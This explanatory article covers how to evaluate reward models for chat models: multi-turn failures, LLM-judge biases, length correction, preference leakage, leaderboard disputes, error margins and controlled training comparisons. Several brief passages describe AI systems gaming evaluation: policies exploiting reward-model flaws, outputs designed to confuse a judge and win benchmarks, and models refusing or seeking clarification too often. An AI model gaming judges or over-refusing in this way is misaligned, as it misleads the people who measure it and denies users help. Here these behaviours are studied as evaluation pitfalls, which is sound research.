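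The repeated runs show whether the models had become less able or just less consistent. Laban and colleagues define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score on a task and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles, both averaged over tasks. A model that always solves six tasks out of ten and never solves the others averages 60, with an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of zero. Another might solve nine of them, each in six or seven runs out of ten, and never solve the tenth. It also averages 60, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

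The models' results looked more like the second case. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 83 to 71 in its good runs and from 70 to 20 in its bad runs. A team that runs each conversation only once could therefore easily mistake a lucky run for evidence of a better reward model.

Much of the drop in score seems to come from the conversation itself. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 with the bulleted list and 59.1 with the pieces spread out. When the user restated everything in a final message, its score rose only to 76.6. That message had all the information in the list, but it came after the model's earlier wrong attempts. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues also compare early and late answers on the coding and mathematics tasks. Conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first tried to answer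 in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The models chose when to answer, so some of this gap may come from differences between the tasks.

Simple remedies helped little. GPT-4o's unreliability was still about 30 points when the randomness of both the model and the simulated user was set to zero. Warning the models that information would arrive gradually raised scores by about 1%. The two reasoning models did no better than the rest, perhaps because they wrote longer replies, which tend to contain more assumptions.

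Translation was an exception. GPT-4o scored 35.9 when it received a German document all at once and 40.9 when it received two sentences at a time. It could translate each sentence as it arrived, without revising its earlier translations. Laban and colleagues call such tasks episodic and argue that most earlier multi-turn tests are episodic too. A model can do well on those tests and still fail when each new message changes the whole answer.

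The drop might be smaller or larger with real users. Laban and colleagues cite a study in which people who had a complete instruction in front of them typed all of it into the chat 34% of the time, so many conversations may not require the model to piece the instruction together. But real users may also change their minds or give up, which the simulated users never did. All six tasks have fairly definite answers, so the size of the drop in creative writing is unknown.

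Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had fallen from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The overall improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new baseline as the bulleted list, and against that baseline the original loss was about 36%.

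These experiments don't show that single-reply rewards caused the losses, because the team tested finished models and did not vary their training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the losses to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than a lack of ability. The remedy also need not involve a reward model. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to handle a task given in pieces as they would if they saw it all at once, with each model serving as its own teacher. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance.

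### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

A more direct way to test the effect of single-reply rewards is to change how far ahead the reward looks. CollabLLM does this by scoring a reply according to how the conversation is likely to turn out:

reward of m = average of R(h + m + f) over possible continuations f

Here h is the conversation so far, m is the model's reply, and f is what follows. To estimate the average, Wu and colleagues sample several continuations of the same reply, in which a language model plays the user for a few more turns and the policy answers. The reward R for each conversation is a measure of task success, such as whether the code passes its tests, plus a language model's rating of engagement, minus a penalty for length. The policy can then learn from these rewards through PPO or DPO.

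Wu and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested it with simulated users:

| Model | Document editing (similarity to target) | Code (% passing tests) | Mathematics (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| CollabLLM (trained with DPO on fresh replies) | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is relative to the stronger baseline. The absolute gains in the table are about two to four points. Interactivity ratings rose much more, by 46.3%, but the training had rewarded engagement directly.

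The most relevant evidence about reward models comes from a smaller comparison on document editing. Wu and colleagues trained some versions of the model with rewards that covered one, two or three turns ahead, and others with rewards based only on the immediate reply. One of the immediate rewards had the same components as the full reward, including engagement and length. The versions trained with the longer-range rewards produced better documents with less text and more interaction. This is good evidence that the reward's horizon matters, at least with simulated users. But none of the immediate rewards came from a reward model trained on human comparisons, so the size of the effect in ordinary RLHF remains uncertain.

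In a study of 201 participants who each wrote a document over at least eight turns, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original Llama. But the study didn't include a version given the same amount of training with single-reply rewards, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra training.

CollabLLM also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate question-answering test, it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90% for the original model. It also sought clarification for 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%.

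### Reward models trained on longer contrasts

Looking ahead requires a simulated user during training. An approach that needs less computation is to keep an ordinary reward model and train it on better examples of conversations. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the usual preference data consists of single-turn pairs or longer conversations that differ only in the last reply. Such pairs give a reward model few examples of conversations that go wrong gradually.

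To fill this gap, the team had Gemini 1.5 Pro continue the same conversation in two ways. In the better version, it answered the user normally, while in the worse one it secretly changed each request into a similar one and answered that. The team then trained one reward model on 73,000 ordinary pairs and another on the same pairs plus about 31,000 of these new ones.

In a test using best-of-N sampling, a chat model wrote two, four or eight replies at each of three turns, and the reward model chose one to continue the conversation. Gemini preferred the conversations built from the new reward model's choices, generally by a wider margin when there were more replies to choose from. Accuracy on RewardBench, which consists mostly of single-turn pairs, rose only from 85.7% to 87.2%.

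However, Gemini wrote the additional training conversations, played the user in the test and judged the outcome, so the new reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. Li and colleagues also did not test whether 31,000 extra single-turn pairs would have helped as much. The new reward model had learned from whole conversations, but it chose each reply without seeing what would follow, so it could still undervalue a good question.

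Judging whole conversations doesn't always work better than judging individual turns. *InterMT* (2025) collected human preferences about both, using conversations that involved text and images, and found that modelling the turn-level preferences generally captured people's values better. One likely reason is that a judgment of a long conversation gives little indication of which reply led to it.

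Tang and colleagues' test for judge models avoids this ambiguity. Each item pairs a sound conversation with one that contains a single flaw in a known turn. In one type of flaw, the assistant picks one reading of an ambiguous question and answers confidently instead of asking what the user meant. They tested 21 language-model judges, which had to identify the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. An ordinary reward model can't name a flaw, but it could score both conversations, which would show directly whether it penalizes an unjustified guess.

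### Which failures belong to the reward model?

A chat model can still learn a lot about conversation from a single-reply reward model, because the reward model's input includes everything that came before the reply. If labelers consistently reject replies that ignore an earlier instruction, the reward model can learn to give such replies low scores. Labelers can also prefer a good question to a hasty guess because they expect it to help later, in which case the score for one reply already includes some of its later value. The MUSIC experiment offers some support for this. Even when the reward model was trained only on ordinary pairs, using it to choose replies led to much better three-turn conversations than the chat model produced without it.

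On many multi-turn benchmarks, the reward model's task also matches the test quite well. MultiChallenge and ComplexIF grade only the final reply, which is the contextual-bandit set-up. If a user mentions a nut allergy and the reward model then gives a high score to a dessert recipe with nuts, it has misjudged text that was in its input. The same is true when it rewards a reply that contradicts an earlier one or edits the wrong version of a document. These are the reward model's errors, even if its training data explains them.

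When a chat model guesses early on what the user wants instead of asking, the guess can lead the conversation astray. If labelers who did not see the later turns preferred the guess to a question, a reward model that favors the guess has reproduced their choice correctly. The fault is then in asking people to judge replies without seeing the consequences, and a more accurate reward model trained on the same comparisons would not fix it. If the labelers preferred the question and the reward model still favored the guess, the reward model is at fault.

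To check whether the reward model caused a conversation to fail, researchers can write a better reply at the point where the conversation went wrong and score both replies with the reward model. If the better reply scores higher, the problem is probably how the policy was trained, or an ability the policy never had.

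## How far can the benchmark's judge be trusted?

Attributing a failed conversation to a reward model makes sense only if the conversation did fail. On MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another language model decides whether it did. Like a reward model, this LLM judge reads replies and returns a grade or a preference, and it can make the same kinds of mistakes.

### Agreement is lowest between similar models

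The usual evidence for LLM judges comes from the paper that introduced MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare replies from six language models, which produced about 3,000 votes. They then measured how often GPT-4 and a randomly chosen person gave the same verdict. These are the results for the first reply in each conversation:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Guessing |
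|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties counted | 66% | 63% | 33% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which is as much as we can reasonably expect of a judge. But the well-known 85% agreement rate excludes more than a third of the comparisons, because someone called a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the replies swapped places. Similar replies probably produce more ties, so the lower rate that includes these comparisons is a better guide to how well GPT-4 can compare similar models.

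Many of the comparisons were easy because the six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. Even with ties left out, GPT-4 and people agreed only about 70% of the time on the most evenly matched pairs of models. Agreement rose to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs.

Two policies that differ only in their reward model are likely to be closely matched. Suppose people prefer policy A's reply to policy B's on 55% of questions, and the judge matches the human choice 70% of the time, with its errors falling at random. The judge then prefers A on 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3, or 52%, of questions, which shrinks the gap from ten points to four. With enough questions, the smaller gap would still be detectable, but adding questions wouldn't help if the judge's errors consistently favored B.

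A benchmark can rank a wide range of models well and still fail to separate models of similar quality. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the paper behind Arena-Hard, found a rank correlation of 89.9% between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, but only 22.6% agreement on a measure that also accounts for uncertainty in the rankings.

### Position, length and self-preference

Zheng and colleagues tested position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, producing pairs of very similar replies. They showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and chose whichever reply came first in 30%. An early version of Claude chose the first reply in 75% of cases. The simplest remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the same reply wins both times.

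In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) used four judges to measure how the order of replies affects win rates. On average, a chat model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, and for one model the difference reached 25 points. In 53 win-rate comparisons that Anand collected from published papers, the median improvement was 7.0 points, so always putting one model's reply first could produce a larger gain than most of these papers reported. AlpacaEval randomizes the order, and MT-Bench avoids the problem by grading one reply at a time.

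To test for verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 replies that contained numbered lists and made each one longer by adding a reworded copy of its list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in only two.

But a judge that resists obvious repetition can still favor longer replies. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to judge its own replies, written under different instructions, against its standard ones. Its win rate was 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Some of the extra detail was surely useful, but a one-line instruction changed the score by more than 41 points without any training. A reward model that only taught a policy to write more could produce a similar gain.

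Evidence of self-preference is weaker. GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own about 25% higher, but Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish whether judges favor their own replies. Dubois and colleagues found that three judges from different companies ranked five models in the same order, and that Claude 3 Opus preferred GPT-4 Turbo's replies to its own. In Anand's data, self-preference explained less than 5% of the judges' disagreements about which chat models were better. Length explained 13 to 17% of the differences between chat models' scores on the public benchmarks.

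Judges also make plain mistakes. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct 14 times, even though it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. Asking it to solve the problem first cut the failures to six, and showing it a reference answer cut them to three. MT-Bench therefore gives the judge reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding.

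### Judging whole conversations

Newer judges are much better, but they still differ widely on long conversations. Tang and colleagues tested whether judges could find and name a single flaw in one of two conversations, then rated judges and test items on one scale, similar to chess ratings. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating at 1959, Claude Opus 4.7 had 1510, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b had 762.

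The hardest flaw to catch was a failure to ask for clarification, with a rating of 1525 for the typical item. Given these ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would succeed on such an item about 92% of the time and Opus 4.7 about 48%. The typical unnecessary refusal had a rating of 849, and Opus 4.7 would catch it 98% of the time. Some of the judges' failures may come from naming the flaw wrongly, since weaker judges labelled far too many flaws as evasion. Labels for missing clarifications were also less reliable, accounting for 11 of the 17 items that a human check rejected.

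Even so, if a reward model has taught a policy to guess instead of asking, a judge with the same weakness may not mark the policy down, and the failure would not show up in the benchmark score.

The best chat model is also not necessarily the best judge. Opus 4.7 did worse as a judge than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and four rewritten prompts did not close the gap. Judges that were good at choosing between two conversations were not always as good at grading one conversation at a time, which MT-Bench requires. The rankings of judges on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.81.

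A judge's rank can also depend on which model wrote the test conversations. GPT-5.5 ranked second among the judges on conversations it wrote, but seventh on those written by Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own conversations and eleventh on GPT-5.5's, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. A benchmark that uses one model both to write conversations and to judge them could therefore overstate how well that model judges.

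### Correcting for length and style

AlpacaEval's length control estimates what the win rate would be if the chat model's replies were as long as the reference model's. Dubois and colleagues fit a statistical model to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers the chat model) = logistic(model term + length term + question term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. The model term represents the chat model's general advantage, and the question term allows for some questions being harder than others. The length term grows with the difference in length but levels off when the difference is large. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted formula then gives a new win rate.

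If the model term is 0.2, the length term is 0.38 and the question term is zero, the sum is 0.58, which gives a win rate of 64%. Without the length term, the win rate is 55%, so the correction attributes nine percentage points to length.

Correcting for reply length made a large difference. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked for short or detailed replies, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A version of Mistral lost ground. It had been tuned with DPO and a reward model called PairRM, which also picked the best of its 16 replies. Before the correction, it won 34.9% of comparisons against the reference, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 with replies less than half as long won 15.8%. Afterwards they were almost level, at 30.0% and 30.2%.

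The correction can also remove real improvements. Suppose training with a reward model leads a policy to add a safety warning whenever someone asks about mixing cleaning products. The replies become longer and better, but the formula can't separate the warning's effect on the judge's preference from the effect of the extra length, so it may subtract some of the deserved gain. It can also raise a terse policy's score based on longer replies that the policy never writes.

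The estimate is least reliable when a policy's replies are all long or all short. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method needs both long and short replies from every model, and that AlpacaEval does not check whether it has them. If every reply from a policy is twice as long as the reference, the data contain no short replies to show how the policy does without the extra length.

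Length control also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's replies to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% by attributing the losses to length. Limiting the size of the length term reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

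Other cheats work without exploiting a correction. Researchers have found that a program that returns the same text to every prompt, or almost no text, can win automatic benchmarks if its output is designed to confuse the judge. A policy is unlikely to learn such a trick by accident, because its reward model would have to reward it. Reading a few replies would expose the trick immediately, so it is worth reading some before trusting a surprising score.

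Chatbot Arena applies a similar correction to human votes. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, did surprisingly well on the site, while Claude did worse than many people expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, reports that the ranking changed after a correction for length and markdown, the formatting that produces headings, lists and bold text. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes reading individual votes and finding that GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. A style correction addresses only the formatting, because users who wanted help and vote against a refusal are judging substance.

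Formatting can be useful too. A numbered list makes a recipe easier to follow, and models that format well may also reason well. A later correction for tone has the same problem. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, acknowledge that a positive tone may accompany better answers, in which case correcting for tone would also remove some of the effect of quality. The safest practice is to report scores with and without each correction, along with the average length of the replies.

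Even a corrected preference may miss what developers care about. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) used a large collection of existing tests to compare LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment, and reported no correlation between the two.

### When the judge and the reward model share a taste

The biases described so far affect every policy that a judge evaluates. A comparison of reward models has a further problem if one of them learned its preferences from the judge or a closely related model.

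Suppose GPT-4 labels the preference data and rates replies that end with a short summary higher than people do. The reward model learns to score these replies higher, and policy training raises their share from 10% to 60%. GPT-4 then grades the policy on MT-Bench and gives each reply with a summary an extra half point. The average rises by 0.25, almost as much as Starling-7B's whole gain, although users may find the replies no better. A policy trained with a reward model that learned from human preferences would not get this bonus, so it would look worse than it is.

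Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had three large "teacher" models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each teacher's answers. They compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, with the teachers as judges. For each pair, they checked how much better each student did when judged by its own teacher than by the other student's teacher.

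For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, based on Mistral 7B, the leakage score was 23.6%. If the two students were equally good overall, this would mean that each teacher gave its own student a win rate of about 62%, while the other teacher gave that student 38%. The score depended heavily on how closely the judge was related to the source of the training data:

| Source of the training data | What the student learned from | Leakage score |
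|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | Written replies | 23.6% |
| A model fine-tuned on the judge's replies | Written replies | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | Written replies | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but another series | Written replies | 2.8% |
| The judge itself | Preferences between replies, through DPO | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to RLHF, because the teacher chose between replies instead of writing them. The leakage was much smaller, but it still left a gap of about five points between the two judges' win rates, not far below the median published improvement of seven. Training with PPO could produce a larger effect, because the policy has many more chances to find what the reward model scores highly, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

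Much of the effect seems to come from presentation. In a repeat of the test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the replies to remove their distinctive style. The judges could not reliably tell which replies came from their own students, so asking a judge whether it recognizes a reply does not guard against the effect.

But a low score doesn't prove that a judge is fair. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage relative to each other, which could mean that neither was biased or that they shared a bias. The main experiment had no human verdicts to settle this. In a separate test with human labels, GPT-4's mistakes favored models related to it by 17.8 percentage points. A warning in the prompt didn't help, but adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of labelled examples reduced the bias to 7.3 points.

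The obvious precaution when comparing reward models is to use a judge from a different model family than the one that supplied the preference labels. If the two reward models learned from different families, the judge should come from a third. A result that reverses when the judge changes reflects the judges more than the reward models.

### Human votes have their own problems

Human votes avoid an LLM judge's quirks, but people respond to length and formatting, and they disagree with each other. Anand reanalyzed ratings of machine-written summaries and found that, relative to the real differences between the systems, experts disagreed about which systems were better several times as much as LLM judges did. Crowd workers disagreed even more.

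However, using more LLM judges can make a result more repeatable without bringing it much closer to what people think. With nine judges and 50 articles, the judges' ranking of the systems became very stable, but the chance of finding the experts' top three systems was still at most 32%, compared with 19% from guessing.

The dispute over Chatbot Arena is mainly about who chooses which scores appear. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private models that Meta tested in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The paper also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, which can make ratings unreliable because the remaining models no longer face the same opponents. Many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the site.

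LMArena, which runs the site, rejected much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that a simulation with an arbitrary amount of noise produced the claim that private testing can add more than 100 points to a score. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. An 11-point gain would raise a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 51.6%. That hardly matters when comparing GPT-4 with LLaMA, but it could easily exceed the effect of a slightly better reward model.

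LMArena also promised that if a model's maker had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the site's first replies, on social media, had avoided the main issue, which was that companies could still test dozens of versions and leave the weaker scores unpublished.

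The two sides also disagree about an experiment in which a model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9% as the share of Arena data in its training rose from zero to 70%. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and 500 fixed prompts, so the result is not evidence about human votes on the site. The objection is fair, but many teams use Arena-Hard to compare policies. If only one of two reward models has Arena data in its training pipeline, its policy may score higher because of familiarity with the benchmark's kind of prompt.

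Another of LMArena's examples shows how noisy the ratings are. The same model, submitted twice, scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of around 20 points or more. If a team changed its reward model and saw a 15-point gain with a similar number of votes, it would have no good reason to attribute the gain to the new reward model.

### How small a difference can MT-Bench detect?

Even a perfectly fair judge would give slightly different averages on different sets of questions. To estimate this sampling error, researchers can subtract one policy's grade from the other's on each question and measure how much the differences vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this paired method because models tend to score low on the same questions, so subtracting removes some of the noise without requiring more questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same advice.

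The 95% margin of error for the average difference is

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. If s is 1.5 points, a plausible guess, MT-Bench's 80 questions give a margin of about 0.33. Starling-7B's gain of 0.28 falls within it. Confirming a gain of 0.1 would take about 860 questions, and confirming its successor's further gain of 0.03 would take about 9,600.

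Anand's measurements suggest that a standard deviation of 1.5 is too low. Across 42 chat systems graded from 0 to 5 on MT-Bench questions, the variance from systems doing better on some questions than others was 0.286. Another 0.267 came from individual judges seeing those strengths differently. The difference between two systems has twice the sum of these variances, or 1.11, which gives a standard deviation of 1.05. On MT-Bench's scale of 1 to 10, this is about 1.9 points, and the margin becomes 0.41. The real margin for these systems is somewhat larger, because this figure leaves out random variation when the same judge grades a reply again. But two policies trained from the same starting model probably behave more alike than Anand's systems, which would make their margin smaller. A team that has the grades for each question can calculate its own margin.

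Some judges favor certain chat models more than other judges do, whatever the question, and adding questions doesn't reduce this source of error. When Anand included it, the smallest difference that one judge could reliably detect with 80 questions was 0.54 on the 0-to-5 scale, or about 0.97 on MT-Bench's own scale. A team needs a difference that large to show that LLM judges in general would prefer one policy. The smaller margin, which leaves out this error, is enough to show that GPT-4 would prefer it on similar questions.

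All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected from published papers were below this threshold, with a median equal to about 0.3 points on MT-Bench's scale. The improvements may still be real, but they are too small for a single judge to establish. The threshold may also be too strict, because the panel deliberately included a weak judge and an outdated one, and used generic grading instructions, which separated the systems less well than MT-Bench's own.

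Adding a second judge often helps more than adding questions. With MT-Bench's instructions, two judges and 30 questions were as reliable as one judge and 77 questions. Having judges choose the better of two replies, instead of grading each one, removed nearly all their disagreement about which systems were better, although this test covered only 11 systems. But a win or loss carries little information. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference was about 10 percentage points for a benchmark the size of AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard, and 37 of the 53 published win-rate improvements were smaller than that. With two judges, the smallest detectable difference fell to a little over 7 points, about the size of the median published improvement.

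## How is a controlled comparison of reward models run?

A fair judge and enough questions can show that one chat model is better than another, but the reward model may not be the reason. A chat model's score also depends on the starting policy, the training prompts, the algorithm, the KL penalty, the tuning effort, the choice of checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the random seed and the evaluator. To attribute a difference in scores to the reward model, researchers have to hold these other factors constant or measure how much they affect the score.

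| Other influence | How it can mislead | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | A stronger one flatters its reward model, while a very weak one can make every reward model look useless | Start all runs from the same saved model and report its score |
| Training prompts | They may resemble one reward model's training data, or the benchmark's questions | Use the same prompts for all, and leave out the benchmark's own |
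| Algorithm | A gentle one may never expose a flaw that another would exploit | Use the same code, then repeat with another algorithm |
| KL penalty | A high one makes all policies alike, while a low one invites overoptimization | Try several values for every reward model |
| Tuning effort | More attempts usually find better settings | Give every reward model the same number of attempts |
| Checkpoint | Picking the best-scoring one adds luck to the score | Fix the stopping point in advance |
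| Random seed | A lucky run looks like a better reward model | Train several policies with each reward model |
| Evaluator | It may share one reward model's tastes | Use a judge unrelated to any of the reward models |

### Starting policies, prompts and code

*PRIOR* (2026) illustrates how much the starting policy matters. It ran the same reinforcement learning, with the same reward for correct final answers, on two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images. The versions differed in their earlier fine-tuning. Over three runs each, one version averaged 69.6% and the other 67.5%. If a team had trained each version with a different reward model, it could easily have attributed that two-point gap to the reward models. The standard deviation between runs also differed, at 0.2 points for one version and 1.1 for the other, so the starting policy affects how many runs a comparison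 needs.

If the starting policy is weak, a comparison can fail to show that a reward model is good. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) applied PPO to 15 combinations of small models and text collections. PPO helped when the starting model already wrote fluently but not when it wrote poorly, perhaps because a policy that rarely produces good replies gives PPO little to reinforce.

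If every run starts from the same policy, the comparison is fair, but the result may hold only for that policy. *It Takes Two* (2024) instead used a grid that paired ten starting policies of increasing quality with ten reward models of increasing accuracy, and trained the pairs on the same prompts with the same PPO settings. Researchers can then average each reward model's results over all the policies and check whether the best reward model for a weak policy is also the best for a strong one. However, a ten-by-ten grid takes at least 100 training runs.

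Training every policy on the same prompts can still favor some reward models over others. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), some reward models did well on test pairs but lagged behind in PPO. These models had either been trained on prompts unlike those used to train the policy or been built from a different base model than the policy. A team that takes its prompts from one reward model's training data therefore gives that model an advantage.

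Small choices in the training code can have similar effects. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, listed more than 20 such choices while reproducing OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts. One is where the program reads the score. A reward model of this kind produces a number at every token, but only the number at the marker that ends the reply is the score. For one summary, that number was 0.65 and the number at the last word was −1.83, so a program that read the wrong position would make a good reward model look bad.

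Another choice is what to use as padding, the filler that brings texts in a batch to the same length. Many programs use the end-of-reply marker. If training ignores filler, it then ignores the real end markers too, and the policy never learns to stop. Its replies run on, and a judge that favours long replies may score them higher. Using the same code for every reward model exposes them all to the same errors, although an error can still hurt one reward model more than another.

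### Identical settings or separate tuning?

The obvious way to treat reward models equally is to give them all the same settings, including the same β for the KL penalty. But reward models use different scales. Suppose one reward model gives exactly twice the scores of another. Its training objective is

average of 2r − β · KL = 2 × (average of r − (β/2) · KL)

Doubling a reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β, because multiplying the whole objective by two doesn't change which policy is best. Two reward models that rank every reply identically but use different scales would therefore train different policies at the same β. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) created a related case by shrinking the gaps between the ground-truth reward's scores for different replies without changing their order. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate but gave a much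 weaker training signal.

Rescaling all the scores to the same spread before training removes the simplest version of this problem. Even then, one reward model may work best with a low penalty and another with a high one. These hypothetical MT-Bench scores show how that could reverse a result:

| | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Reward model B | 8.2 | 7.9 | 7.7 |

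With β fixed at 0.1, A wins by 0.2 points. If each reward model gets its best setting, B wins by 0.1. Both results are correct. A developer who wants to swap a new reward model into an existing pipeline needs the first, while one who plans to tune the pipeline anyway cares more about the second.

Separate tuning has the same problem as private testing on Chatbot Arena, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. Suppose all settings are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best of three scores will then be about 0.8 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 1.5. A team that tries ten settings for its own reward model and three for a rival's therefore gives its own an average advantage of about 0.7 points. Giving each reward model the same number of attempts removes most of this advantage, and rescoring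 the chosen policies on new questions removes the luck that came from the old ones.

Tuning can also leak information from the final test. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a "minimal" search that settled on penalties of 0.02 and 0.03 because the policy was improving according to a gold reward model, a trusted stand-in for true quality. This is a sensible way to find working settings, but if researchers also use the gold reward model to compare methods, some of the winner's lead may come from the search. Using a separate judge for tuning avoids this problem.

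Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained a policy at each of several penalties, for a number of steps fixed in advance. They plotted the reward from a larger reward model against the policy's distance from its starting point, which shows whether one reward model gives better policies at every distance or only at some. They also had a separate language model judge the replies, because the larger reward model was trained on the same data as the smaller ones and might share their errors. Using several penalties is probably the fairest answer to the dilemma, but it multiplies the number of training runs by the number of penalties.

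### How much do repeated runs differ?

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the prompts and the words the policy samples. Repeating a run with a new seed shows how much the score varies when only the seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. It found that the variance between runs of one training recipe was roughly twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show.

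Several recent studies of reinforcement learning report the variation between runs. *QLPO* (2026) tests a method for shortening a model's reasoning, *SD-Search* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching, and *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trains a model on questions about images. *MLToolBench* (2026) trains agents to do machine-learning work. The table compares each new method with a standard one, in percentage points:

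| Study | Runs per method | Standard deviation between runs | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QLPO*, 7-billion-parameter model | 3 | 0.4–0.5 | 0.3 |
| *QLPO*, 3-billion-parameter model | 3 | 0.6–0.7 | 0.4 |
| *SD-Search* | 5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* | 3 | 0.3 | 3.15 |
| *MLToolBench*, familiar tasks | 3 | 0.6–1.0 | 20.8 |

One run of each method would have been enough to detect the gain of 20.8 points, but it would have given almost no evidence about the gains of 0.3 and 0.4, which *QLPO* describes as small relative to the variation between seeds. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, the difference between two runs, one of each method, has a 95% margin of about 2.8 points. Averaging four runs of each method would halve that margin.

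With very few runs, the standard deviation is uncertain, so the margin has to be wider. In the visual reasoning study, the gains for the three seeds were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. The 95% interval for the average gain ran from 1.64 to 4.65, because an interval based on three differences uses a multiplier of 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96.

Larger models may vary less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of training models to write code, found standard deviations of about half a point or less for models with 32 billion parameters and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. But all these studies use tasks with checkable results. Scores could well vary more for chat models, because chat benchmarks add the judge's errors and a model may learn to exploit a flaw in a learned reward model in one run but not in another.

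The closest test of two rewards comes from Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide when an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. One reward counted only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. The policies scored 0.520 and 0.549 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, and the untrained model scored 0.536. These scores don't show that one reward helped and the other hurt, because repeating one objective with new seeds produced enough variation to cover the differences. Mendi and Bent warn that comparing single runs "can mistake seed variance for an objective effect".

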